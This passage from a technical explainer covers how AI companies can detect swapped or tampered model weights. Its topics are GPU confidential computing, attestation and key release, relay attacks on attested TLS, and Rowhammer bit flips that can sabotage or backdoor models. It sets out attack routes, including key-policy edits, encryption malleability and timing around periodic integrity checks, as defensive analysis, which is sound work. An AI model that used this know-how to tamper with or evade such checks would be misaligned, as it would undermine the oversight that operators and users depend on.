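Loading the weights is slower too. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, because a single processor core handles each GPU's encryption. The same paper also reports an encrypted speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. Dividing Llama-3.1-405B's 810 gigabytes evenly among eight GPUs and loading them in parallel would take about 10 seconds at the higher encrypted speed, 29 at the lower, and 2 without encryption. Even 29 seconds is short compared with the 300 seconds Yuan and colleagues measured for starting models of that size.

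NVIDIA ran its own test on a server with the newer B300 chips, using a model with 397 billion weights. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and it measured losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. These losses agree reasonably well with Asad and Grunseid's figures, although NVIDIA sells the product it tested.

Engineers also lose access to detailed performance counters, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode because they could reveal what the GPU is computing. A separate developer mode turns them back on, but it shows up in the attestation report, and a verifier should reject a production server that uses it.

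### Accelerators without their own protection

Anthropic serves Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and NVIDIA's confidential mode covers only its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper written by an AI security company with Anthropic, describes a "bridge" design for accelerators that have no such mode or don't use it. The processor's protected environment treats the accelerator as an extension of itself. There are two ways to build it:

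- The processor or hypervisor allows only the protected program to reach the accelerator. It could, for example, reserve certain processor cores for the program and let only those cores use the connection.
- The protected environment is an entire virtual machine, and the accelerator belongs to that machine. This is simpler, but an attacker then has a whole operating system in which to look for flaws.

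The white paper calls the approach "not airtight" because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. An attacker with access to the connection could change the weights in transit, and without authentication tags the accelerator would not detect the change. The accelerator also can't sign a report about its firmware. On both points, the company has to trust whoever operates the hardware, which may be acceptable if it rents the machines and mainly worries about its own employees.

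Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stronger design than NVIDIA's, in which only the accelerator holds the key to the encrypted weights. The main processor would pass the encrypted weights to the accelerator without being able to read them, so a flaw in the virtual machine would no longer expose them. To prevent a weight swap, though, the accelerator itself would have to check the weights against the reference hash or accept only weights with an authentication tag from a trusted source.

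### Many GPUs and many machines

On Hopper, a company that wants to protect a model across several GPUs has to assign all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between that machine and the GPUs but, for performance reasons according to Gu and colleagues, doesn't encrypt the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. Someone who could intercept the NVLink traffic could alter intermediate results, and so the model's answers, without changing any weights.

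Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software took longer to arrive. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed a limit of one B200 per virtual machine. A user later reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that systems with eight protected B200s were working.

Very large models may need more than one server, and some companies use some machines to process prompts and others to write answers. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly, which the confidential mode doesn't allow. Instead, the data has to go from the first GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to the second GPU, with a staging buffer at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model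 down. The verifier also has more to check, because one server with the wrong weights could change the whole group's answer.

Processor and GPU manufacturers are working on a replacement for the staging buffer. The GPU would read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt everything on the PCIe link. NVIDIA's driver would no longer have to protect each type of message separately, an approach that left headers and pointers readable on the H100. A network card with the same support could also exchange data with the GPU directly. Both the processor and the GPU need to support the new method, which was not yet available on Asad and Grunseid's system in June 2026.

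NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, avoids some of these problems by protecting a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every connection in it is encrypted. A model that fits in one rack would not need to send data between separately protected servers. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. Gu and colleagues examined only the H100, so their work doesn't show whether the rack's protections behave as NVIDIA describes.

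## Making a failed check stop the service

Attestation only produces a report, so a server can keep answering users even when its processor and GPU attest that it is running the wrong software. To stop a weight swap, the company has to withhold something the server needs, such as the weight file, a key or users' requests, unless the report passes the check.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

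*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) explains the parties to an attestation, using terms from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The *attester* is the machine that produces signed *evidence* about itself. The *verifier* compares the evidence with approved values and issues a result. The *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to go ahead. In an AI company, the attester would be the server with the GPUs, the verifier might be a program that the security team runs, and the relying party could be the router that passes users' requests to the server.

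The server's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. This reveals to the verifier who is connecting to the server and when, which chatbot users may not want. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier and then shows the result to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport that a government issued earlier.

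Either way, the relying party needs to know that the evidence is fresh. A nonce, a random number from the verifier, ensures this only if it changes each time. Vulners' *Duplicate Advisory* records a flaw in Keylime. The nonce was hard-coded, so an intruder could replay an old quote.

Fresh evidence also goes out of date, because it describes the server as it was when it produced the evidence. A company that repeats the check every hour could miss a change for up to an hour.

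### Four places to refuse

Different parts of the serving stack can act on a failed check, and an intruder has a different way round each of them:

| Who refuses | What the server loses | How an intruder could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The server's kernel | The altered weight file, or the altered block of it | Start the server with a kernel that doesn't check |
| A key service | A key it needs to read the weights or to join the network | Change the key service's policy, or use weights that need no key |
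| A router | Every request that would come through that router | Take over the router, or send requests around it |
| The user's device | That user's requests | Relay evidence from another machine, or serve users who don't check |

The kernel acts first, through IMA appraisal or dm-verity, and needs no other machine. The other three places are outside the server, so they can still respond if an intruder has removed the kernel's check.

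### Key release, step by step

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for *key release*. The company stores its weights encrypted and gives the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation passes. A small program called the loader runs inside a protected environment on the server, and a key service holds the key:

1. The company encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.
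2. The host copies the encrypted file into the protected environment, where the loader can't read it yet.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and gets an attestation document that includes the public one.
4. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service, through the host, and sends the document.
5. The key service checks the document's signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If they don't match, it sends no key.
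6. If they match, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.

The host relays every message in steps 4 to 6 but can't read the decryption key, because the temporary private key never leaves the protected environment. An intruder who copied the attestation document and sent it from another machine would get a reply that only the original loader could decrypt.

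Companies usually use *envelope encryption*. They encrypt the weights with one key, then encrypt that key with a second key that stays in the key service. The loader sends its attestation document and the encrypted first key to the service, which decrypts the key, so the service never has to handle hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post accompanying the white paper, describes the company's own version. Most of its serving software changes often, so the company leaves it outside the protected environment, where it can send requests to a loader but cannot access decrypted data. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. A TPM measures the loader's boot process, and a "keyserver" checks whether the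 result is acceptable.

Anthropic called this early research and did not say whether or when it would use the design in its products. It planned to rely on its cloud providers for the security of the hypervisor and the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. An attacker at the provider could therefore tamper with the loader's memory after the keyserver had approved the loader.

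### Where to keep the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

- **The cloud provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient, because some providers' services can already check attestation documents. The company has to trust the provider and everyone who can administer its account there.
- **A key service on the company's own machine.** This keeps the key away from the cloud account. The company has to build the service securely, write the code that checks attestation documents and protect a connection that may cross the internet.
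- **A key service inside the protected environment.** The key never leaves the protected hardware. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this arrangement, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

An attacker can defeat the first option without breaking any cryptography, by changing the policy on the decryption key. Suppose they take over an administrator's account at the cloud provider, find the encrypted weights in storage and see which key protects them. The key's policy allows decryption only by a loader with an approved measurement, so the attacker edits it to allow their own account too. The key service then grants their decryption request, even though the hardware has measured everything correctly and its signatures are all valid.

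Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack as a way to steal weights. An attacker who wanted to replace the weights could make a different edit, adding the measurement of a loader that accepts any model. The key service would then give that loader whatever keys an approved server gets, including any that let it receive users' requests.

Moving the key service to the company's own machine stops an attacker who has only the cloud account. Someone at the company still administers that machine and can change its rules, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the move eliminates the risk of policy edits seems too strong. Requiring several people to sign each policy change, as with a model's manifest, would protect better against an insider.

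The third option removes the administrator, but some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage of their own, so a key created inside one disappears when it restarts. The company could keep one such machine running continuously and hold the key in its memory, though this would complicate the engineering. A fleet of servers makes this harder, because machines start and stop constantly and have to share secrets that outlive any one of them, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out.

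An outdated policy can also be dangerous. If the company retires a loader after finding a security hole but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the hole and obtain the key from inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this rollback attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The company has to remove old measurements promptly to prevent it.

### Approved code can load unapproved weights

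The key service in this design approves the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can run many models, so its measurement is the same whichever model it loads. Their threat model covers the integrity of the code and the confidentiality of the data, including the weights. Anthropic's post describes a signature check on the programs the loader runs but none on the weights.

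An attacker who controls the storage could therefore leave the loader unchanged and give it a different file. Whether the swap works depends on how the loader handles that file.

A loader that also accepts unencrypted weights offers no protection. If it accepts only encrypted weights, the protection depends on the type of encryption. Some methods combine the data with a stream of random-looking bits using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If four bits of the weights are 1011 and the corresponding bits of the stream are 0110, the encrypted file contains 1101. An insider who knows the original weights but not the key can XOR those weights with the encrypted file to recover the stream, then use it to encrypt bits of their own choice. To make the server load 0001, they write 0111 to the file, which the loader decrypts to 0001.

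*Authenticated encryption* prevents this by adding a tag that nobody can compute without the key. The loader rejects any file whose tag is wrong. But a valid tag shows only that someone with the key, or with permission to use it, encrypted the file, and there may be more of those people than the company realises. With envelope encryption, an attacker can generate a key, encrypt a malicious model with it and have the key service encrypt that key. This requires permission to encrypt, which companies may guard less carefully than permission to decrypt. The service later decrypts the attacker's key for the loader, which accepts the malicious model because its tag is valid.

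An attacker could achieve the same result with a fake key service. The host carries the loader's connection, so it could direct the loader to the fake service, which would supply a key that matches the attacker's file. The loader therefore has to verify the key service's identity as carefully as the key service verifies the loader.

Even if only one honest person can encrypt models, the loader can still accept the wrong model, because a withdrawn model still has a valid tag, and so does any other model that the company encrypted with the same key. The company can include the model's name and version when it calculates the tag, so that the loader rejects a file that belongs to another model.

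The more direct solution is for the loader to also compare the weights with a reference hash. Modelwrap does this by including the root hash in what the processor measures, so a key service that approves the measurement also approves the weights. A generic loader could instead check a signed manifest and report which model it found.

A server needs the decryption key before it can hash the decrypted weights, so the attestation that releases that key can't include their hash. It could include the hash of the encrypted file instead. Alternatively, the company could use two keys. The loader would get the decryption key first, hash the decrypted weights, and then send a second attestation with the hash in it to get the key that lets the server receive users' requests. A server with the wrong weights would load them but couldn't receive requests.

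### Refusal by the user's device

A user's device can refuse to send readable data to a server that fails the check, without relying on the company's key service or routers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way, according to Apple's 2024 account of the design. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public log that it can add to but can't quietly rewrite. Each server presents an attestation that includes a public key. The user's device checks the attestation, confirms that the measurements appear in the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can decrypt it. A tampered server can't read the request even if a router sends it there.

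The log protects users against Apple as well as intruders. An Apple employee who wanted to send one person's requests to special software would have to put that software's measurements in the log, where outside researchers could see them. An attacker who could get a malicious release approved and logged would still succeed, at least until somebody inspected it. An AI company would also have to log the hash of its weights, or software that checks them.

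Apple can do this because it controls the software on the user's phone. A chatbot that people use in a web browser has no such software. The chatbot's operator could put the checking code in the web page, but the page comes from the operator's own servers, and an intruder who controlled them could send a page that always reports success.

A router inside the company can check on behalf of those users. Every request has to pass through it, so ordinary users are covered without installing anything. A few routers are also easier to guard than thousands of GPU servers. Users still have to trust the company to run the routers properly.

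### Relay attacks

A device or router that checks evidence also has to know that the evidence came from the machine at the other end of its connection. Many systems try to ensure this with *attested TLS*, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, showed that several of these systems could fail. In the simplest version of the attack:

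1. The user's software tries to connect to a genuine server, but an attacker intercepts the connection and answers.
2. The user's software sends a nonce and asks for evidence.
3. The attacker connects to the genuine server and passes on the nonce.
4. The genuine server produces evidence that includes the nonce, and the attacker sends it back.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the measurements and the nonce, and finds them all correct.
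6. It sends the user's request, encrypted with a key that it shares with the attacker.

The user's software has verified one machine and sent its data to another. The attacker can forward each request to the genuine server so that the answers look normal. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Endpoint-Substitution Relay". The attacker could instead answer with their own model. The user would then be talking to a malicious model even though the check had succeeded and no weights on the genuine server had changed.

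The nonce proves that the evidence is fresh, but it doesn't say whose connection the evidence belongs to. Designers have therefore added other values. In a longer document for the IETF, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report tests of seven combinations. All seven put the evidence into the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on their keys:

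| What the evidence includes | Where the researchers found it | Strongest link achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | No system named | None |
| A value computed from the client's first message | No system named | The initial shared secret |
| The server's public key | No system named | None |
| The attestation nonce and the value from the first message | No system named | The initial shared secret |
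| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, and a prototype from an industry group | None |
| The attestation nonce, the value from the first message and the server's public key | A draft internet standard | The initial shared secret |

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted can be written as a rule about any piece of evidence *e*:

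client accepts *e* on a connection with key *x*, and server produces *e* on a connection with key *y* ⇒ *x* = *y*

In a relay attack, the client shares key *x* with the attacker, and the attacker shares key *y* with the genuine server, so the rule fails. The researchers tested the rule for three keys that TLS derives in turn: the initial shared secret, the key for the client's last handshake message, and the key that encrypts the user's data. None of the seven combinations satisfied the rule for the second or third key. A fix the researchers proposed satisfied it for the second.

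They doubt that any evidence inside the handshake can satisfy the rule for the third without further assumptions. TLS computes the data key from all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, including the evidence, so a server can't put a value into the evidence that it can only compute once the evidence is complete.

### How serious the flaw is

The attack is harder when the evidence includes the server's public key, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key. *CVE-2026-33697*, the public catalogue entry for the flaw, covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. It describes an attacker who has extracted the server's temporary TLS key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, extracting the key requires physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour.

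Sardar and colleagues stress that intra-handshake attestation can fail "even without physical access". Both accounts can be right. Some attacks on processors run entirely in software, and a bug in the server's code can leak a key. Some companies also create the key on another machine and copy it to the server after it starts, so both machines hold it.

The researchers overstate the danger by comparing the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 to the equal score of Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the memory of many web servers. Anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, whereas the scoring details in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) list this attack as complex and requiring the attacker to already have some local access.

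Whether Meta's system is vulnerable is less clear. Sardar and colleagues list it as vulnerable on the grounds that it ties the evidence only to the client's TLS nonce. If so, the attacker would need no private key. But Meta's white paper describes a report that also contains the hash of a public key, which should defeat an attacker who only forwards messages. Sardar and colleagues' timeline of vendor acknowledgements includes none from Meta.

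### Fixes and the search for a standard

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and the catalogue entry appeared in March 2026. OpenCVE's entry listed partial measures, such as updating firmware and checking more fields of the report, but no complete workaround. In July, the industry group behind the prototype declared it vulnerable and archived it, and the people who wrote the affected draft standard withdrew their proposal.

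Privasys, another company that makes software for confidential virtual machines, archived two of its implementations in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) described the same kind of mistake in a Privasys product for Intel processors and GPUs. The product's evidence contained the nonce and a hash of the server's public key, but nothing from the live session. New versions fix the mistake.

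Contrast, a system from the company Edgeless Systems, had a further weakness. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted valid evidence from any machine with the right software, wherever that machine was. An attacker who could intercept traffic and had physically broken one machine's protections could use its evidence to impersonate any other machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a remedy for this kind of attack, in which a machine also proves which organisation it belongs to. An AI company that owns its servers could more simply check evidence against a list of its own processors.

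Sardar's preferred solution is to send the evidence after the handshake, when the data key already exists. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, of which Sardar is also the first author, specifies how. Both sides use a standard TLS function to derive a 32-byte value from the secrets of their connection. The server then puts this into its evidence:

binding value = H(public key || exported value)

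Suppose an attacker relays the evidence from the genuine server to a user. The attacker's connection to the server and the user's connection to the attacker export different values. The user's software computes the binding value from its own connection, finds that it differs from the one in the evidence, and refuses to continue. The attacker can't change the value in the evidence because the hardware has signed it.

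The method adds some delay because neither side may send any data until the attestation is complete, and the draft forbids the shortcut that lets a returning client reconnect without a full handshake. The connection also works before the check finishes, so a program could use it too early. At a meeting of the IETF working group on the subject, recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters doubted that a formal analysis could show how to prevent this. Gu, Chen and colleagues approach the problem by putting a gate in front of the program that holds back its outgoing traffic until verification succeeds, which requires no changes to the program.

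The working group has not settled on a method. In March 2026, it planned to adopt a list of use cases first and then judge the proposals against them. In a poll recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 19 of 26 people had not read the latest version of a rival proposal for attestation during the handshake. IETF's July slides, *SEAT Architecture*, would allow attestation both during and after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake then adds complexity without adding security. Their own draft, last updated on 2 November 2026, had still not been adopted by the working group.

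A company doesn't have to wait for a standard. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research breaks one way of tying evidence to a connection and leaves the rest of confidential computing intact. Anjuna sells a competing design, in which a machine must pass attestation before it receives its secrets, but the argument is sound. In the key-release steps above, the key service encrypts its reply with a public key from inside the attestation document. An attacker who relays the document can't decrypt the reply without the matching private key. Apple's devices likewise encrypt requests to an attested key. Either method would still fail if its private key leaked.

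### An unchecked server beside the checked one

These methods protect only a relying party that demands evidence. Somebody who controls the company's network could set up another server with different weights and no protection, and send some users' requests to it. The checked servers would still pass every test. A user whose software verified the connection would notice, but most users of a website would not.

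Key release makes this harder if the unchecked server needs a key to join the company's network or to identify itself to users. An insider may still get around it. For example, whoever controls the company's domain name can usually obtain a new certificate for it without needing the protected one.

Outside auditors have the same problem. An auditor could check the evidence from time to time, but an operator who recognised the auditor's requests could send them to a checked server. Even if the operator couldn't recognise them, the auditor would detect a diversion only if one of the auditor's own requests went to an unchecked server. If the operator diverted 1% of requests at random, an auditor who made 100 checks would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one diversion.

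The company could also compare totals. Suppose its routers forward a million requests in a day, and the checked servers use a scheme like Duddu and He's to sign statements for 990,000 answers. The other 10,000 requests either failed or went elsewhere. The comparison works only if the insider can't alter the routers' count, and it would miss requests diverted before they reached the routers.

### Checks that cause outages

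A check that *fails closed* stops the service when it can't confirm the system's integrity, while one that *fails open* lets the service continue. Only a check that fails closed stops an attacker from swapping the weights, but it also gives the attacker an easy way to cause an outage. Someone who can overwrite the shared weight file can change a single byte, and every server that loads the file will refuse it. This is easier than building a convincing malicious model.

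The company can also cause this itself, because updates change the TPM's registers. If engineers install new firmware on 1,000 servers before anyone adds the new values to the approved list, a key service that requires an exact match will refuse all of them when they restart.

How quickly an outage spreads depends on where the check is. If a key service fails, servers that already have their keys continue to work, and the company loses capacity only as machines restart. If 2% of servers restart each hour, a five-hour failure would take about 10% of them offline. If a router uses a verifier to check every new connection and the verifier fails, new users lose access at once.

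The key service therefore becomes a target. GitLab's *GHSA-3ccm-4qq2-5wrp* (2026) describes a bug in Contrast's coordinator, which can decrypt data on behalf of other machines. The coordinator didn't check that encrypted messages were at least 12 bytes long, so a shorter one crashed the function handling it. Web servers written in Go, the language Contrast uses, normally confine such a crash to one request, so this bug may have done little harm. But a similar bug that crashed the whole coordinator could stop every new server from starting.

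Running several copies of the key service reduces this risk. But for especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs it. That gives an attacker fewer chances to misuse it, but the company would struggle to add servers during a sudden burst of requests.

Companies will want an emergency override, because each minute of an outage costs money and the engineers on duty may be fairly sure the alarm is false. An attacker can exploit the override by causing an outage, waiting for someone to switch off the check, and then loading a malicious model. An override that restores the last approved version would be safer than one that skips the check, and the company could require two people to authorise it.

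## Changes to the weights after they are loaded

Weights can pass every check at loading and still change while the server is running. Security engineers call this a gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. Hashing a copy in protected memory closes the short gap while the weights load, but not the longer gap between loading and later use. If a server hashes its weights once and then runs for 30 days, it produces its last answers with weights that were last checked a month earlier.

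Code inside the protected machine can change the weights most easily. The serving program loads them into GPU memory and can overwrite them later, so an attacker who takes over that program can too. Programs that run on the GPU can also have bugs. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an attack in which bad input made a GPU program jump to a function it should not have run. NVIDIA's GPUs also lack the memory setting that ordinary processors use to stop data from running as code.

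An attacker might also change the weights through a flaw in the GPU's driver, which controls which programs can use which parts of GPU memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values written by the GPU without checking them. By altering such values, they gained full control of the computer. In a confidential virtual machine, the driver runs inside the protected environment, so a similar attack might expose the programs that check the weights, but the researchers did not test this.

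An attacker may also be able to change bits in the memory chips without writing to them at all.

### The cost of hashing before every request

Hashing all the weights before each request would shorten the gap to the length of one answer. For a large model this takes too long. Kimi K2's 554 gigabytes would have to travel back to the processor over the encrypted links, which carry about 10 gigabytes per second each:

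- Over one link, 554 ÷ 10 gives about 55 seconds.
- Over eight links, 554 ÷ 80 gives about 7 seconds.

The processor then has to hash the data. At the speed of Duddu and He's prototype, 64 cores sharing the work would need about half a minute.

Hashing the weights inside the GPUs would avoid the transfer. Each of eight GPUs would hold about 69 gigabytes, which it could divide into blocks and hash in parallel, as in a Merkle tree. At an assumed 1 terabyte per second, hashing would take 0.07 seconds, and repeating it for 14 requests per second would take up nearly all of the GPU's time. At 100 gigabytes per second, it would take 0.7 seconds, so a GPU could not repeat it for two requests per second. To keep the delay to 10 milliseconds, each GPU would have to hash almost 7 terabytes per second.

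Lindenmeier and colleagues considered hashing on the GPU to summarise a record of which code had run. They found that it slowed the GPU unacceptably, and suggested that future chips include a dedicated hashing circuit. Such a circuit could also hash the weights to check them, and would be harder to tamper with than a hashing program.

### How long a change could go unnoticed

Less frequent checks are much cheaper. Reading all the weights back once an hour would occupy the eight links for 7 seconds, or 0.2% of the time. A server could also hash a random 1% of the blocks every minute, which takes about 0.07 seconds of transfer each time. The table assumes that the server restarts every 30 days and that an attacker changes one block and leaves it changed:

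| Check | Average time before detection | Longest time | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At start-up only | 15 days | 30 days | None while running |
| All blocks, every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 7 seconds per hour |
| Random 1% of blocks, every minute | About 100 minutes | No fixed limit; a 5% chance of more than 5 hours | 4 seconds per hour |
| All blocks, before every request | Until the next request | Until the next request | 7 seconds per request |

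Sampling does worse than the hourly check here because the change is small, but it does better on larger changes, so a company could use both. An edit spread over 500 blocks, for example, would have less than a 1% chance of escaping the first sample, and the server would probably detect it within a minute.

An attacker who knows when the hourly check runs could restore the original weights just beforehand. Running the check at random times makes this harder. The company also needs reference hashes for the weights as they are arranged in GPU memory.

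### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Accessing one row repeatedly and rapidly can make cells in nearby rows leak charge until a bit flips. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. It lets a program change data it has no permission to write, so a firewall around GPU memory doesn't prevent it.

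*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate GPU. *GPUBreach*, from the same University of Toronto laboratory, used bit flips to gain control of all GPU memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) produced far more flips and bypassed error correction. In all three attacks, the attacker had to run an ordinary program on the GPU but did not need administrator rights.

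| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | Some GPUs without | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100, laptop RTX 3080 | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 | Off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | Defeated on an A6000 |

All the GPUs with flips use a type of memory called GDDR6, common in workstations and cheaper cloud servers.

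GPUHammer produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory that Lin and colleagues tested, but one was enough to ruin a model's accuracy. They attacked five image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Five of those bits form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. If the leading 0 becomes a 1, the weight becomes 32,768 and dominates the rest of the calculation. A single flip of this kind reduced one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

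This sabotage is crude, because a model that gets nearly every answer wrong is easy to notice. A subtler attack, such as planting a backdoor, requires flipping particular bits. Earlier research had shown that bit flips can plant a backdoor, but GPUHammer produced only a few flips, so the attacker had little choice of target.

GPUBreach removes that limit. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which memory, and could then read and write all of it. An attacker could use this access to replace the weights. The researchers used it to copy a language model's weights and to change a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The changed instruction reduced the accuracy of five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. It left the weights intact, so a hash of them would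 have matched. A periodic check should therefore cover the code in GPU memory too.

*Error correction* stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory system can repair mistakes. On these GPUs, it can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. It uses about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in the GPUHammer tests. Two cloud providers were renting out vulnerable GPUs with error correction switched off. NVIDIA recommends switching it on. Until GPUThor, error correction stopped every known Rowhammer attack on a GPU.

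GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat the correction. Lin and colleagues switched error correction on for an A6000 and attacked four sections of its memory. They recorded 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly. In that case three bits had flipped, but the GPU treated the pattern as a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit, and the program continued with the wrong data.

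The researchers used this to take control of the host computer after about four days of preparation. They could use even the detected errors, because the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds before stopping. Each detected error forces a reset, so an attacker who only wants an outage could cause roughly one an hour.

### Whether data-centre GPUs are vulnerable

NVIDIA's main data-centre chips, including the H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory. None of the three papers reports a bit flip in this kind of memory. The researchers tested two older chips that use it, the A100 and the A30, but not the H100 or B200.

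These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the memory is immune. The GPUHammer paper cites tests in which special equipment flipped bits in an earlier generation of high-bandwidth memory. The A100 also has error correction built into its memory chips, which may have hidden single flips. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. GPUThor raised the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in a little over a year, so a failed attack on another chip may reflect the limits of the method.

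NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which blocks the version of the attack where an outsider's program shares the GPU's memory with the model. The attacker would first have to run GPU code inside the protected virtual machine, and GPUBreach lists the result in that setting as unknown. A company that serves only its own model gives users no way to run such code, and none of the three attacks works by sending prompts. A service that ran customers' GPU programs beside the model would be at greater risk.

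### Checking layers and code while the model runs

Sampling already exists for small models on phones and similar devices. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built a system to stop resellers from replacing a manufacturer's model with their own. It checks a *watermark*, a hidden pattern of bits that the manufacturer builds into each layer by adjusting its weights slightly:

1. After every 100 tokens, a protected program picks a few layers at random.
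2. The device copies those layers into protected memory.
3. The program runs each layer on secret test inputs and decodes the watermark from the output.
4. If any bit is wrong, it blocks the model and resets the device.

Suppose an attacker changes *t* of a model's *M* layers and the program checks *k* layers each time. The chance that the change escapes *r* checks is:

P(escape) = [C(*M* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*M*, *k*)]^*r*

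C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *M*. If an attacker alters four of a model's 36 layers and each check covers four, the chance of escaping one check is 61%. The chance of escaping all ten checks in a 1,000-token session is 0.7%, or 31% if the attacker alters only one layer.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 15 billion weights. The checks added 8–9% to the time per token and about 7% to energy use. Running the entire model in the protected environment instead would have added more than 470% to the time.

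The watermark could miss a very small edit, because a layer with one slightly different weight may still produce the right bits. A company that already has reference hashes could detect any edit in a sampled layer by sampling layers in the same way and hashing them. AttestLLM also relies on the device's operating system to report changes to the model's memory, and an attacker inside a server might control the operating system.

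WarpGuard checks code instead of weights. Before deployment, it maps the permitted jumps between pieces of a program, on both the processor and the GPU. While the program runs, WarpGuard records the program's path and sends the record to a verifier, which looks for jumps that aren't on the map. WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor started, from where, and with what settings. Together, these records can reveal an attacker who diverts a program, alters it before it reaches the GPU, or substitutes a different approved one. In a test, WarpGuard caught the attack that made a GPU program jump to the wrong function.

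WarpGuard would not detect altered weights, because Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude changes to data inside the GPU from its scope. It might also miss GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, because it hashes a GPU program when the program first starts and reuses the result, and because a program that skips one branch may still follow a permitted path.

WarpGuard slowed eight image-processing models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 on a small NVIDIA computer for robots, even when it recorded only which functions ran. Recording more detail slowed them by a factor of 15 to 120. The prototype also briefly keeps its records in GPU memory, where an attacker who had taken over the GPU program could alter them.

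### Recomputing answers on a trusted copy

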